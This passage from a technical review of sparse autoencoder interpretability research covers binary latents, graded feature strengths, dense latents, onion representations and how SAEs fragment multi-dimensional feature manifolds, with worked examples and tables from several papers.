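Researchers can also allow more than one active value. Using two levels, 1.5 and 3.5, cuts the error in the first example from 1.25 to 0.25 and keeps 80% of the variation among active values. Quirke and colleagues cite earlier work that rounded strengths to 8 bits, or 256 levels, after training. The number of levels at which the loss stops falling is a rough measure of how finely graded a latent is. For a rare latent, the loss is more informative when measured only on tokens where the latent fires, because the average over all tokens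 will hardly change.

### What weak firings can mean

Templeton and colleagues applied the binning step to four latents from Claude 3 Sonnet to show that labels fit weak firings less well. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the label for about 1,000 firings of each latent. The researchers picked the four latents for their straightforward labels, so the sample is not representative.

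The cause of a falling score can't be determined from the score alone. Templeton and colleagues add another possible cause to those already described: the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low strengths. They labelled one latent "transit infrastructure" because it fires strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, but it also fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. A broader label, such as "passages through things", might fit both the strong and weak firings.

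The explanations predict different things, so further experiments can separate them:

| Explanation | What the weak firings depend on | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Other strong features with overlapping directions | Subtract those features from the activation and run the encoder again |
| Flaw in the dictionary | The particular SAE | Train SAEs with other random seeds and sizes, and see whether the same inputs still fire weakly |
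| Label too narrow | A theme that the label misses | Write a new label from the low and middle bins and score it on fresh passages |
| Degree or confidence | The amount of the property, or how clear the evidence for it is | Vary that amount in otherwise identical prompts, then edit the strength and see whether the output shifts by degrees |

In the earlier SAE example, the interference check would subtract (3, 0, 0), the part of the activation along latent 1's direction. This would reduce latent 4's dot product from 1.96 to 0.16.

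Interference and degree are hard to separate when related concepts have overlapping directions. If the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on Alcatraz, the cause may be that the two landmarks' directions overlap, but that overlap may itself reflect the similarity the model has learned between the two places. A smooth decline through related topics is evidence of degree rather than noise. Quirke and colleagues describe a latent without such a decline. In the top 70% of its activation range it fires inside Python documentation strings, but at lower activations it fires in various contexts unrelated to code.

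### Training with binary strengths

Quirke and colleagues trained a binary SAE from scratch so that its dictionary could adapt to fixed strengths. It works like a TopK SAE, except that after the encoder selects the k largest values, it sets each positive one to 1. This step has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient training can't pass through it. They therefore used a *straight-through estimator*, which applies the hard step when computing the output but substitutes the slope of a smooth curve, the sigmoid, when adjusting the weights.

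They also built binary *transcoders*. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it predicts the output of a component, here an MLP, from that component's input. Most of the experiments used *skip-transcoders*, which add a direct linear map from input to output, so the latents only have to account for what the linear map misses. Transcoder directions can have any length, so some binary latents can have larger effects than others, but each latent's effect is the same every time it fires.

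The base models were two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. For the smaller one, Quirke and colleagues trained each design with three random seeds and several values of k. They scored labels for 100 latents in each of four layers. One of the two scoring tasks, *fuzzing*, highlights a token and has Llama 3.1 predict from the label whether the latent fires there. The F₁ score combines the share of Llama's positive predictions that are correct with the share of real firings it identifies.

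The binary skip-transcoders matched or beat the continuous ones on a plain average over latents, in every layer and at every k. But they explained less of the variance, and substituting their output for the MLP's raised the model's cross-entropy more.

The binary skip-transcoders also developed latents that fire extremely often. In layer 9 of SmolLM2-135M, the most active one fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10%. These ultra-high-frequency latents had low scores, and the passages on which they fired had no visible theme. They barely affect a plain average of the scores because they are few. If 99 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on 50% and scores 0.5, the plain average is 0.90. The average weighted by how often each latent fires is 0.57.

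With that weighting, the advantage in the smaller model disappeared, and the continuous skip-transcoders often came out slightly ahead. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information an ordinary latent carries in its weak firings had moved into the high-frequency latents. They call their main result negative and do not recommend binary coders for most purposes. They also suggest that polysemanticity may be impossible to remove entirely, but say they cannot prove it.

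The paper's own results for SmolLM2-1.7B don't fit this conclusion well. The binary skip-transcoder stayed ahead after weighting, with a fuzzing score of 0.80 against 0.66, compared with 0.88 against 0.78 before weighting. This was a single training run at one value of k, so it doesn't overturn the result for the smaller model, but it leaves open whether the effect holds in larger models.

Binary latents also did better than expected at *sparse probing*, which tests whether a classifier restricted to a few latents can detect a named concept. After a final round of tuning, the binary skip-transcoders scored higher than the continuous ones in three of the four layers tested, for example 67.8 against 60.4 in layer 9. They scored lower in the first layer, 64.0 against 69.1. Dropping the strengths may do no harm when the task is only to detect whether a concept is present.

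If the model's features were all on/off, each with a constant magnitude, a good binary coder would reconstruct activations as well as a continuous one. The binary coder's extra error in these experiments therefore counts against a purely on/off account, though training difficulties may contribute to it. The missing information may not concern the input, because continuous strengths also let a coder correct for overlaps among its own directions. Binary latents can also still represent graded values in combination. For example, three binary latents with parallel directions of length 1, 2 and 4 can produce any whole number from 0 to 7 along the same line, although no single latent's label would describe that value.

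Labeling can fail on binary latents too. Quirke and colleagues examined one with a perfect score, which fires on "search" and related words, and found several instances of those words where it did not fire. The scoring missed these instances because its negative examples were random passages. Quirke and colleagues propose mixing binary and continuous latents in one dictionary, with the proportion learned from the data.

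### Other binary codes

A different training method might avoid the high-frequency latents. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use an encoder that outputs 1 for every non-negative value and 0 for every negative one, without fixing how many latents may be active. To keep this code simple, they penalise entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each bit is across a batch of 512 activations, and also penalise bits that vary together. A standard SAE applies its sparsity rule to one input at a time, so it does little to stop a latent from firing on almost everything.

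In a 2025 version of the paper, Cho and colleagues compared their autoencoder with several SAEs of the same width. In layer 11 of Llama 3.2 1B, the autoencoder had 5,464 active latents and a TopK SAE had 3,417. Labels fitted at least some of the firings of 3,882 latents in the autoencoder and 2,540 in the TopK SAE. The autoencoder's average label score was lower (0.36 against 0.44), which they attribute to complex or vague features. In layer 5, the TopK SAE scored higher on all three measures.

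These counts depend on what "active" means. Because many bits can be on at once, Cho and colleagues count a bit as significant when its value differs strongly from its own average. A bit that is 1 on 99% of inputs would therefore count as significant mainly on the 1% where it is 0. The rule is reasonable, since the rare value is the informative one, but it may partly explain the reported absence of dense latents.

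Cho and colleagues expect their method to break continuous attributes, such as the red, green and blue values of a colour, into several bits. The number of active latents grew from 3,012 in layer 5 to 6,120 in layer 14, and they tentatively suggest that later layers contain more continuous features to break up. The 2026 version of the paper adds a step that recombines several bits into a real number before decoding, to recover some of the lost information.

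*ISBC* (2026) applies binary coding outside language model activations. It turns the fixed vector that represents a document into a list of bits, then reconstructs the vector from them. The researcher sets the length of the list and the target number of active bits. The code can be useful for describing documents, but because the researcher imposes this format, it is not evidence that the original vector was made of on/off features.

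### Near-discrete states in a 3D model

The claim that a network's own features are close to on/off needs a different kind of evidence. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Dora-VAE. This network compresses a three-dimensional object into a set of vectors, each tied to a point on the object, and rebuilds the object from them. The team trained a continuous SAE on 53,000 objects, with 512 latents, about eight of them active per vector.

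Most latents marked position, each firing only on points within one or more bands along an axis. The bands were unexpected because three graded coordinates would be enough to locate a point. When the researchers gradually removed one such latent, parts of the object vanished and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding along the axis. Swapping one latent for another moved parts of the object into the second latent's region with their local shape intact.

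Miao and colleagues then removed latents in steps of 5%, from fully present to fully absent, and recorded the error in the rebuilt object at each step. They did this for 16 latents per object, 848,000 removals in all. The error typically rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The larger a removal's total effect, the sharper the rise, and for the removals with the largest effects, the halfway point of the rise clustered near 50%. The researchers interpreted this as a switch between two states.

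The slow start is weaker evidence than it looks, because a purely linear decoder would also produce one. Removing a fraction t of a latent would change that decoder's output in proportion to t and the squared error in proportion to t², so the error curve would start slowly and reach half its final height at t = 0.71. A linear decoder cannot explain the levelling-off at the end or the halfway points near 0.5, but a nonlinear decoder could, even if the feature itself were graded. Dora-VAE predicts which points in space the object occupies, which is nearly a yes/no output, so its error may stop growing once a part has disappeared.

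Partial removal can produce vectors that may never occur naturally, so the curves show how the decoder responds between two states, not how often real strengths fall between them. A histogram of each latent's natural strengths would show that more directly. The stripes could also come partly from the SAE, since dividing an axis into bands is an efficient way to keep few latents active. The evidence supports a threshold-like response to many positional latents in Dora-VAE. Miao and colleagues leave testing on text and image models to future work.

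### Strengths that encode a value

Language models provide clear examples of features whose strength carries information. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B questions about six numeric properties, including year of birth, population and latitude, using 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They recorded the activation at the end of each name and used it to predict the number the model would answer. The predictions used partial least squares, a regression method that finds the directions that vary most closely with a chosen quantity.

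Seven directions out of 5,120 dimensions accounted for 91% of the variance in birth years. A small number of directions accounted for at least 79% of the variance in five of the six properties, but only 43% for elevation. When the researchers shuffled the numbers or used random vectors, they found no predictive directions.

They then moved activations along individual directions and asked the question again. Llama 2 normally gives 1902 as Karl Popper's year of birth. Along one direction, the most negative edit produced 1880, and increasingly positive edits produced 1929, 1957, 1968 and 2012. An on/off label could not describe that direction's effect. But the scale is far from exact. The answer often stayed the same over several steps and then jumped, and along another direction the negative edits gave 1882, 1619 and then 1815, which are out of order.

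Heinzerling and Inui use "direction" for any low-dimensional subspace, and the models they tested typically needed two or three dimensions to reach 80% of the achievable fit, so the code is not strictly one-dimensional either. Their results are stronger evidence that position along a line affects the output than that one line holds everything the model encodes about a year.

### Dense latents

Some quantities, such as position in the sentence, are relevant on every token, so a feature that represents one conveys nothing just by being active. This may explain some of the dense latents (those active on more than 10% of tokens), which researchers had often suspected of being training artefacts.

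*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests that suspicion on activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equally large set of ordinary latents had no such effect, so the density comes from something in the activations themselves.

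Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Knowing which latent is active gives only the quantity's sign, and the latent's strength gives the magnitude.

To identify the quantities, the researchers projected activations onto each dense latent's direction and correlated these projections with distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Some latents in early layers tracked position within a sentence or paragraph, and others, throughout the model, tracked position in the whole text. The researchers used the full projection rather than the latent's strength because the SAE sets values below a threshold to zero. A probe that uses only SAE strengths can therefore miss part of a graded code.

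Another pair of directions tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. The pair lies in a region of activation space that has little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one of the directions made the predictions more certain, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers fixed the scaling factor of the normalisation step, which divides each activation by its size. This suggests that a larger value along the direction makes the whole activation longer, so normalisation shrinks the other components and flattens the predicted probabilities. If so, the size of the value matters, and a label based on the passages that activate the direction most strongly would be unlikely to reveal that.

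A dense latent is not necessarily graded. Some early-layer latents fire mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. These words are common, but whether a word is one of them is a yes/no distinction. The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

These findings make the high-frequency latents of Quirke and colleagues harder to dismiss, because the uncertainty latents also are hard to interpret from the passages on which they fire, yet have a function. A binary coder may use its most frequently active latents to approximate graded quantities such as uncertainty, though neither group has tested this.

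### Storing order by magnitude alone

In the examples so far, strength encodes how much of something there is. A network can also use strength to keep items separate. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to memorise and repeat up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30. These networks read one token at a time and update a single state vector.

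A miniature version shows the code that the smallest networks learned. Let symbol A have the direction (1, 0) and symbol B the direction (0, 1), and let the first, second and third positions have the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

To read it, the network picks the largest component, outputs A and subtracts (1, 0). The remainder is (0.01, 0.1), where B's component is largest, so the network outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.1). That leaves (0.01, 0), which gives A again. The sequence B, A, A would be stored as (0.11, 1). Both directions are active in both cases, so knowing only which directions are active is not enough to distinguish the two sequences. Csordás and colleagues call these *onion representations*, because the network must peel off each layer to reach the next.

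They tested the idea by editing the state so that the network would output a different symbol at a chosen position. One kind of edit was based on the assumption that each position has its own subspace, and another on the assumption that each pair of neighbouring symbols does. A third kind, the onion edit, subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one's, both multiplied by a learned scale for that position. The table gives the share of edits that worked.

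| Edit | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Only the onion edit works on the two smallest networks. Replacing its learned scale settings with fixed ones lowered its success in the 64-dimensional network from 87% to 21%. The onion edit also works on the large networks, which clearly have separate subspaces, so its success alone does not show which code a network uses. Two findings together identify the code in the small networks. The linear edits fail on them, and they gradually reduce the weight of each new symbol in all dimensions at once, while the largest network closes off separate dimensions at different times.

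Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the claim that networks use only linear representations. The counterexample is limited because the code suits a task in which the network needs the items in a fixed order, it appeared only in small networks, and nobody had checked for it in transformers when the paper came out. The authors argue that language models might still be under similar pressure to compress, since they have to fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream.

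The experiment also shows a weakness in the last step of the strength test. A standard probe may miss information in a feature's strength because it decodes the strength in the wrong way. Neither a linear probe nor a nonlinear probe that predicted all the symbols at once could recover the sequence from the final state of the 64-dimensional networks. But a probe designed to decode one symbol, subtract it and then decode the next was right about 98% of the time.

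## What a standard sparse autoencoder does with a multi-dimensional feature

A single latent has one fixed direction, so it can only reach points on a ray. When a feature's values lie on a circle, the SAE can cover them in two ways. It can use a few latents as coordinate axes, with two firing at most points, or it can use many latents, each firing on its own short arc. The sparsity rule penalises or caps firing, but the loss doesn't penalise using more of the dictionary's latents, so training favours the second option.

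### Why sparsity favours many latents

If only one latent may fire for this feature and the circle has radius 1, the SAE does best by projecting each point onto the nearest latent's ray. This leaves an error of sin φ, where φ is the angle between the point and the ray. An error of at most 0.1 requires φ to be at most 5.74°, so each latent covers an arc of 11.48°. Since 360/11.48 = 31.4, the circle needs 32 latents. On a sphere, each latent covers a round cap with 0.25% of the surface, so the sphere needs at least 399 latents. The true number is higher because round caps can't cover a sphere without overlapping.

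| Values of the feature | Latents needed if one fires at a time, error 0.1 | Latents needed as coordinate axes, no error |
|---|---|---|
| Circle (2 dimensions) | 32 | 4, with up to 2 firing |
| Sphere (3 dimensions) | At least 399 | 6, with up to 3 firing |
| Sphere in 4 dimensions | About 4,700 or more | 8, with up to 4 firing |

Each axis takes two latents, one for each sign.

An L1 penalty also favors using more latents, even though it doesn't limit how many fire. A point halfway between two axes requires activation strengths of 0.71 and 0.71, a total of 1.41, while a latent pointing straight at it requires only 1. If the two nearest latents reconstruct each point exactly, the average total strength is 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.003 with 32, so most of the reduction comes from the first few extra latents.

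Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of the count. Let a feature occupy d dimensions, with values at distance t from zero, and let at most k latents fire for it, where k is smaller than d. To keep every error below ε, the number of directions N must satisfy

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

The constant C does not depend on ε. With k = 1 the exponent is d − 1, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many directions for a circle and a hundred times as many for a sphere. At a fixed small error, the number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Once k reaches d, d directions are enough, however small the error. The theorem allows negative strengths, which halves the counts in the table. It also assumes that the values fill some patch of directions in the subspace. A thin curve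 winding through several dimensions does not fill such a patch, and needs far fewer latents than the formula gives.

A typical SAE lets dozens of latents fire on each input, so the bound matters only when features compete for them. Dalili and Mahdavi show this competition in TopK SAEs trained on artificial features. They counted the latents that made up 90% of the contribution to each feature's subspace. When 64 latents fired per input, a 16-dimensional feature used 31.8 latents, close to the 32 needed for two per coordinate axis. When only 32 fired, it used 646.8 latents and reconstruction got worse. The count for four-dimensional features stayed near 8, also two per axis.

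Their other result is that extra latents lower the average L1 loss even when the existing latents already form a perfect set of axes for the plane. They write the loss as half the squared error plus λ times the total strength, so shrinkage leaves each axis latent short by λ. For a point well between two axes, the reconstruction therefore misses by (λ, λ), an error of length 1.41λ along the diagonal. A new latent on the diagonal would initially reduce the error term by 1.41λ per unit of strength and raise the penalty by only λ. With λ = 0.1, a point at 45° on the unit circle has a loss of 0.131 using the axes and 0.095 using the diagonal latent alone. The same argument works for any direction in the plane that isn't an axis.

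This is one cause of feature splitting, and it differs from the splitting of a broad concept into narrower ones. The proof compares dictionaries using the best possible strengths for every input, which a trained encoder may not reach. Dalili and Mahdavi also note that the proof does not cover TopK SAEs or show that training must end in a fragmented dictionary. Their example from an SAE on layer 8 of Mistral 7B still fits the prediction. They selected 77 latents that respond to month names, and the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the group's activation on those names.

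### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In *compact capture*, one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point, and the group is no larger than the manifold's ambient dimension. The latents work as coordinates.
- In *shattering*, different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different latents.
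- In *dilution*, neighbouring parts share many latents, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by the interpretability company where the study was done, gives an example from the temperature curve. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end, and a latent labelled as being about extreme heat fires at the other. Each label is reasonable, but neither shows that the two latents belong to one scale.

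Bhalla and colleagues also prove that compact capture is possible under four conditions:

1. The manifold lies in a flat subspace of d dimensions.
2. The dictionary contains d directions that span exactly this subspace.
3. No two directions in the dictionary have a dot product as large as 1/(2d − 1), ignoring its sign.
4. The SAE reconstructs points on the manifold with an error of at most some small λ.

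An idealised encoder, orthogonal matching pursuit, then rebuilds every point from those d latents alone, with an error proportional to λ. It repeatedly picks the direction that best fits the part of the point not yet explained. A real SAE computes all its latents' strengths in one step and may pick worse latents.

The third condition is very strict. For a plane the limit is 1/3, but any additional direction in the plane lies within 45° of one of the two axes, and so has a dot product of at least 0.71 with it. A single extra latent in the plane therefore breaks the condition, as does the pair of opposite latents that an ordinary SAE uses for each axis. The theorem shows that a dictionary meeting its conditions would be used tidily, but not that training produces such a dictionary, and the L1 result above is a reason to expect that it doesn't.

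### A benchmark with known manifolds

To see which outcome training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six variants of each, 48 manifolds in total, placed them in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space, and scaled them to the same typical size. Each activation was the sum of one random point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such activations, using nine values of k from 3 to 25.

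Their main score is *restricted R²*. For each manifold, they take the inputs on which it is active and pick, one at a time, the n decoder directions that explain most of its true contribution. They then set all other latents to zero, decode, and calculate the share of the contribution's variance that the result reproduces. If the score is near 1 when n equals the manifold's ambient dimension, the autoencoder has captured the manifold compactly.

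The score peaked near k = 4. According to Bhalla and colleagues, the SAE shatters manifolds when k is too low and dilutes them when k is too high, because it can then use redundant latents for each point.

The best k is uncertain. Only one tested value, 3, lies below the reported peak. The shapes have an average ambient dimension of about 2.6, so four active manifolds would need about ten latents in total to serve as axes, but k = 4 allows only one per manifold. A second analysis in the same paper, based on which latents fire together, finds the cleanest grouping at k of about 8 to 16, which fits this count better. The benchmark also probably has more room for its features than a language model does. If a segment counts as one dimension, the 48 subspaces total 126 dimensions, just under the 128 available.

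### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They used five designs: the standard L1 type, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which limits how many latents fire across a batch of inputs) and Matryoshka (which trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They obtained the manifolds from the same kind of prompts as the temperature curve, such as "The date is" followed by one of 199 years.

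Restricted R², averaged over manifolds and SAEs, rose with the number of latents allowed and levelled off only when that number was well above the manifolds' ambient dimensions. The paper concludes that current SAEs dilute these manifolds. Some of the extra latents are unavoidable, because latents can only have non-negative strengths, which alone can double the number that a subspace needs. The average could also hide differences in how well an SAE captures each manifold. Nobody knows a manifold's true contribution in a real model, so the score is less reliable there than in the benchmark.

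*Tuning curves*, which neuroscientists use to show how strongly a nerve cell responds to each value of a stimulus, can also show how strongly a latent fires at each point along a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues plotted them over calendar years for the ten most relevant latents in each SAE. Many latents rose and fell smoothly over a limited range of years and overlapped with their neighbours. Most SAEs had some latents that indicated the decade and others that responded to the last digit, firing at every tenth year. Identifying a year takes both kinds, and a label such as "years ending in 7" would not show that the latent helps to locate a point on a timeline.

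For the days of the week, researchers mapped *receptive fields*, the regions where each latent dominates. They sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space that best fits the weekday activations, ran each point through the SAE and coloured it by the latent that fired most strongly. Different latents dominated the regions around individual days, but the borders depended on the SAE's design. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while L1 SAEs divided it with flat boundaries. The borders therefore partly reflect the SAE, even where the arrangement of the days comes from the model.

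### Can one manifold absorb the dictionary?

If adding latents always improves the reconstruction of a manifold, a larger SAE might use its extra latents to tile the manifold more finely and never represent rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as dividing N latents among features to minimise the total loss. The i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. The model assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent helps reconstruct only one feature.

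If features are on/off, each needs only one latent, so N latents cover the N most common features. If features are manifolds and β is greater than α, tiling each one with more latents soon brings little further benefit, and the number of features represented grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, that number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that represent a new feature shrinks towards zero.

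A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which only the most common feature was a manifold, with α = 0.5 and a much smaller β. The SAE found just 3 million features, and the manifold took the other 97% of the latents. A rough calculation gives the same figure. The SAE stops adding features when the next one would reduce the loss no more than another latent on the manifold would. This happens when i^1.5 = n^(1+β)/β, where i is the number of features found and n is the number of latents on the manifold. With β = 0.05 and n close to 100 million, i is about 2.9 million.

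Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on two exponents that nobody has measured properly. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues measured how often latents fire in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2. They found that frequency falls with rank at slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, and read this as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs outside the dangerous regime. Latents that tile manifolds or combine features would also distort the estimate. To estimate β, they trained SAEs on single artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the SAEs kept using more latents past 10,000, with β near 0.05, whereas on a circle they could use only dozens.

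When they also let the distance from zero vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped improving at about 2d latents for a d-dimensional feature, the number needed for coordinate axes. They consider varying distance more realistic and say this is probably the strongest argument against the danger.

The encoder probably explains why Michaud and colleagues' result may seem to conflict with Dalili and Mahdavi's finding that extra directions always help under an L1 penalty, which applies at any distance above a minimum. A ReLU latent fires when a weighted sum passes a threshold. To fire only within 5.74° of its direction at distance 2, it needs a threshold of 1.99, and then it never fires at distance 1. This encoder therefore has difficulty maintaining narrow arcs, even if the best possible strengths would use them. A TopK encoder compares latents with one another, which depends much less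 on distance. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on these manifolds, so their reassuring result may not hold for TopK SAEs.

They also looked for signs that real SAEs use thousands of latents to tile one small manifold, which would make many latents point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents did. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they checked, those neighbours never fired in 250 million tokens. In an SAE for the vision model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, though these may just be duplicates.

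Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. The lack of crowding in Gemma makes an extreme takeover less likely, but it is consistent with the dilution in Llama. If eight latents are spread evenly around a circle, the cosine similarity between neighbours is only 0.71, so a search for near-duplicates would miss them.

### Instability across training runs

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn partly different latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could explain this. Two axes span the same plane after any rotation within it, and an even tiling of a circle covers it equally well after any rotation, so each run may reach a different solution.

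In the most direct test, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

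Although unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also fitted those of another SAE well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

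This supports the idea that runs choose different directions within a shared region, but the region is not an obvious manifold. Its effective dimension was 59–65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for stable latents. If the model was the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, that is roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two needed for a circle of weekdays. Latents evenly spaced around a circle would not register as unstable anyway. With eight latents, for example, each latent in one run would be within 22.5° of a latent in the other, however the two sets were rotated, giving a cosine similarity of at least 0.92.

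The content of the unstable latents also suggests a different explanation, that they may be unstable simply because they respond to rare triggers that matter little to the loss. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels, against 11.3% for stable latents. Removing them did little harm to reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency.

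The design of the SAE has a large effect as well:

| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | Latents firing per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% |

All of these SAEs received the same activations, so the model's geometry alone cannot explain the differences. The increase with k fits the manifold explanation, since there are more ways to choose axes when more latents fire. The low figure for L1 is harder to interpret. The penalty may select one solution, or the SAE may have so many overlapping latents that nearly every one has a match.

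Too little training may also explain some of the disagreement between SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. A good deal of the disagreement between small SAEs may therefore disappear with more data. However, this experiment compared amounts of data, not random starting points. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share also fell early in training, but then stayed at about 8% up to 10 billion tokens.

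Both explanations can be right. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on more and more data converge on the same latents only if, among other conditions, the best solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. A feature that looks the same after rotation violates that condition, and adding data would not change this.

We would also expect latents to be unstable if the network had no features to find, and most were unstable when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. They present the shared subspace as evidence for one mechanism and do not claim that it explains every unstable latent. A sharper test would start from a known manifold, such as colours, and check whether its latents change more between training runs than other equally rare latents.

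### What good reconstruction preserves

Bhalla and colleagues think SAEs can preserve a feature's geometry even when they fragment it across latents. If an SAE reconstructs every point on a manifold to within an error ε, the distance between any two reconstructed points differs from the original by at most 2ε. For example, if the seven days of the week lie on a regular heptagon of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart and days two steps apart are 1.56 apart. An error of at most 0.1 changes each distance by at most 0.2, so every day keeps the same nearest neighbours, regardless of how many latents the SAE uses to reconstruct the heptagon.

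The guarantee applies only if reconstruction is good on the manifold itself. SAEs are usually scored by the variance they explain over all activations, and one that explains 85% could entirely miss a manifold that accounts for 1%. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at individual manifolds. For days and colours, they took the three most relevant latents and projected the model's activations onto the subspace spanned by the latents' directions. This recovered the continuous shapes more faithfully than using the latents' strengths as coordinates. The directions therefore capture the right subspace, even where the strengths distort the shape.

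They also compared SAEs of different designs. Decoder directions and firing patterns on random text both matched poorly between SAEs. But when they compared only points on one manifold, the firing patterns matched strongly. The SAEs had divided up the same manifold in different ways.

This defence supports interpreting latents in groups more than it supports the usual practice of labelling them one at a time. The SAE's output still contains the information about a temperature or a weekday, but that information is spread across a group of latents, and training doesn't identify which latents form a group. Researchers have to work that out afterwards, for instance from which latents fire together.

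## Finding multi-dimensional features in a trained model

Researchers who suspect that a model stores a particular concept on a curve can write prompts that vary the concept and examine the activations. If they have no particular concept in mind, they have to search, and the methods described here do this by sorting an SAE's latents into groups that may each belong to one feature. Engels and colleagues group latents that point in similar directions, while Bhalla and colleagues group latents whose firing patterns depend on one another.

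### Varying one concept in a template

Bhalla and colleagues obtained their temperature and colour manifolds by filling a sentence template with many values and recording Llama 3.1 8B's layer 19 activation on the last token.

| Concept | Template | Activations | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Today it's [number] degrees Fahrenheit outside | 150 | Line |
| Age | They are [number] years old. | 99 | Line |
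| Day of the week | It's [time] on [day] | 420 | Circle |
| Year | The date is [year] | 199 | Helix |
| Colour | The hex code [code] is for the color | About 900 | Paraboloid |
| Country | The geographical coordinates [pair] are in the country of | About 4,000 | Tree |

("Line" here includes a bent line, as long as its ends do not meet.)

The wording of a template determines what it can reveal. The last token of the age sentence is the full stop, so the age is represented there only if the model has carried it forward from earlier tokens. The colour prompt never names a colour, so the model has to infer it from the code. The weekday prompts also vary the time, so each day yields a cloud of points.

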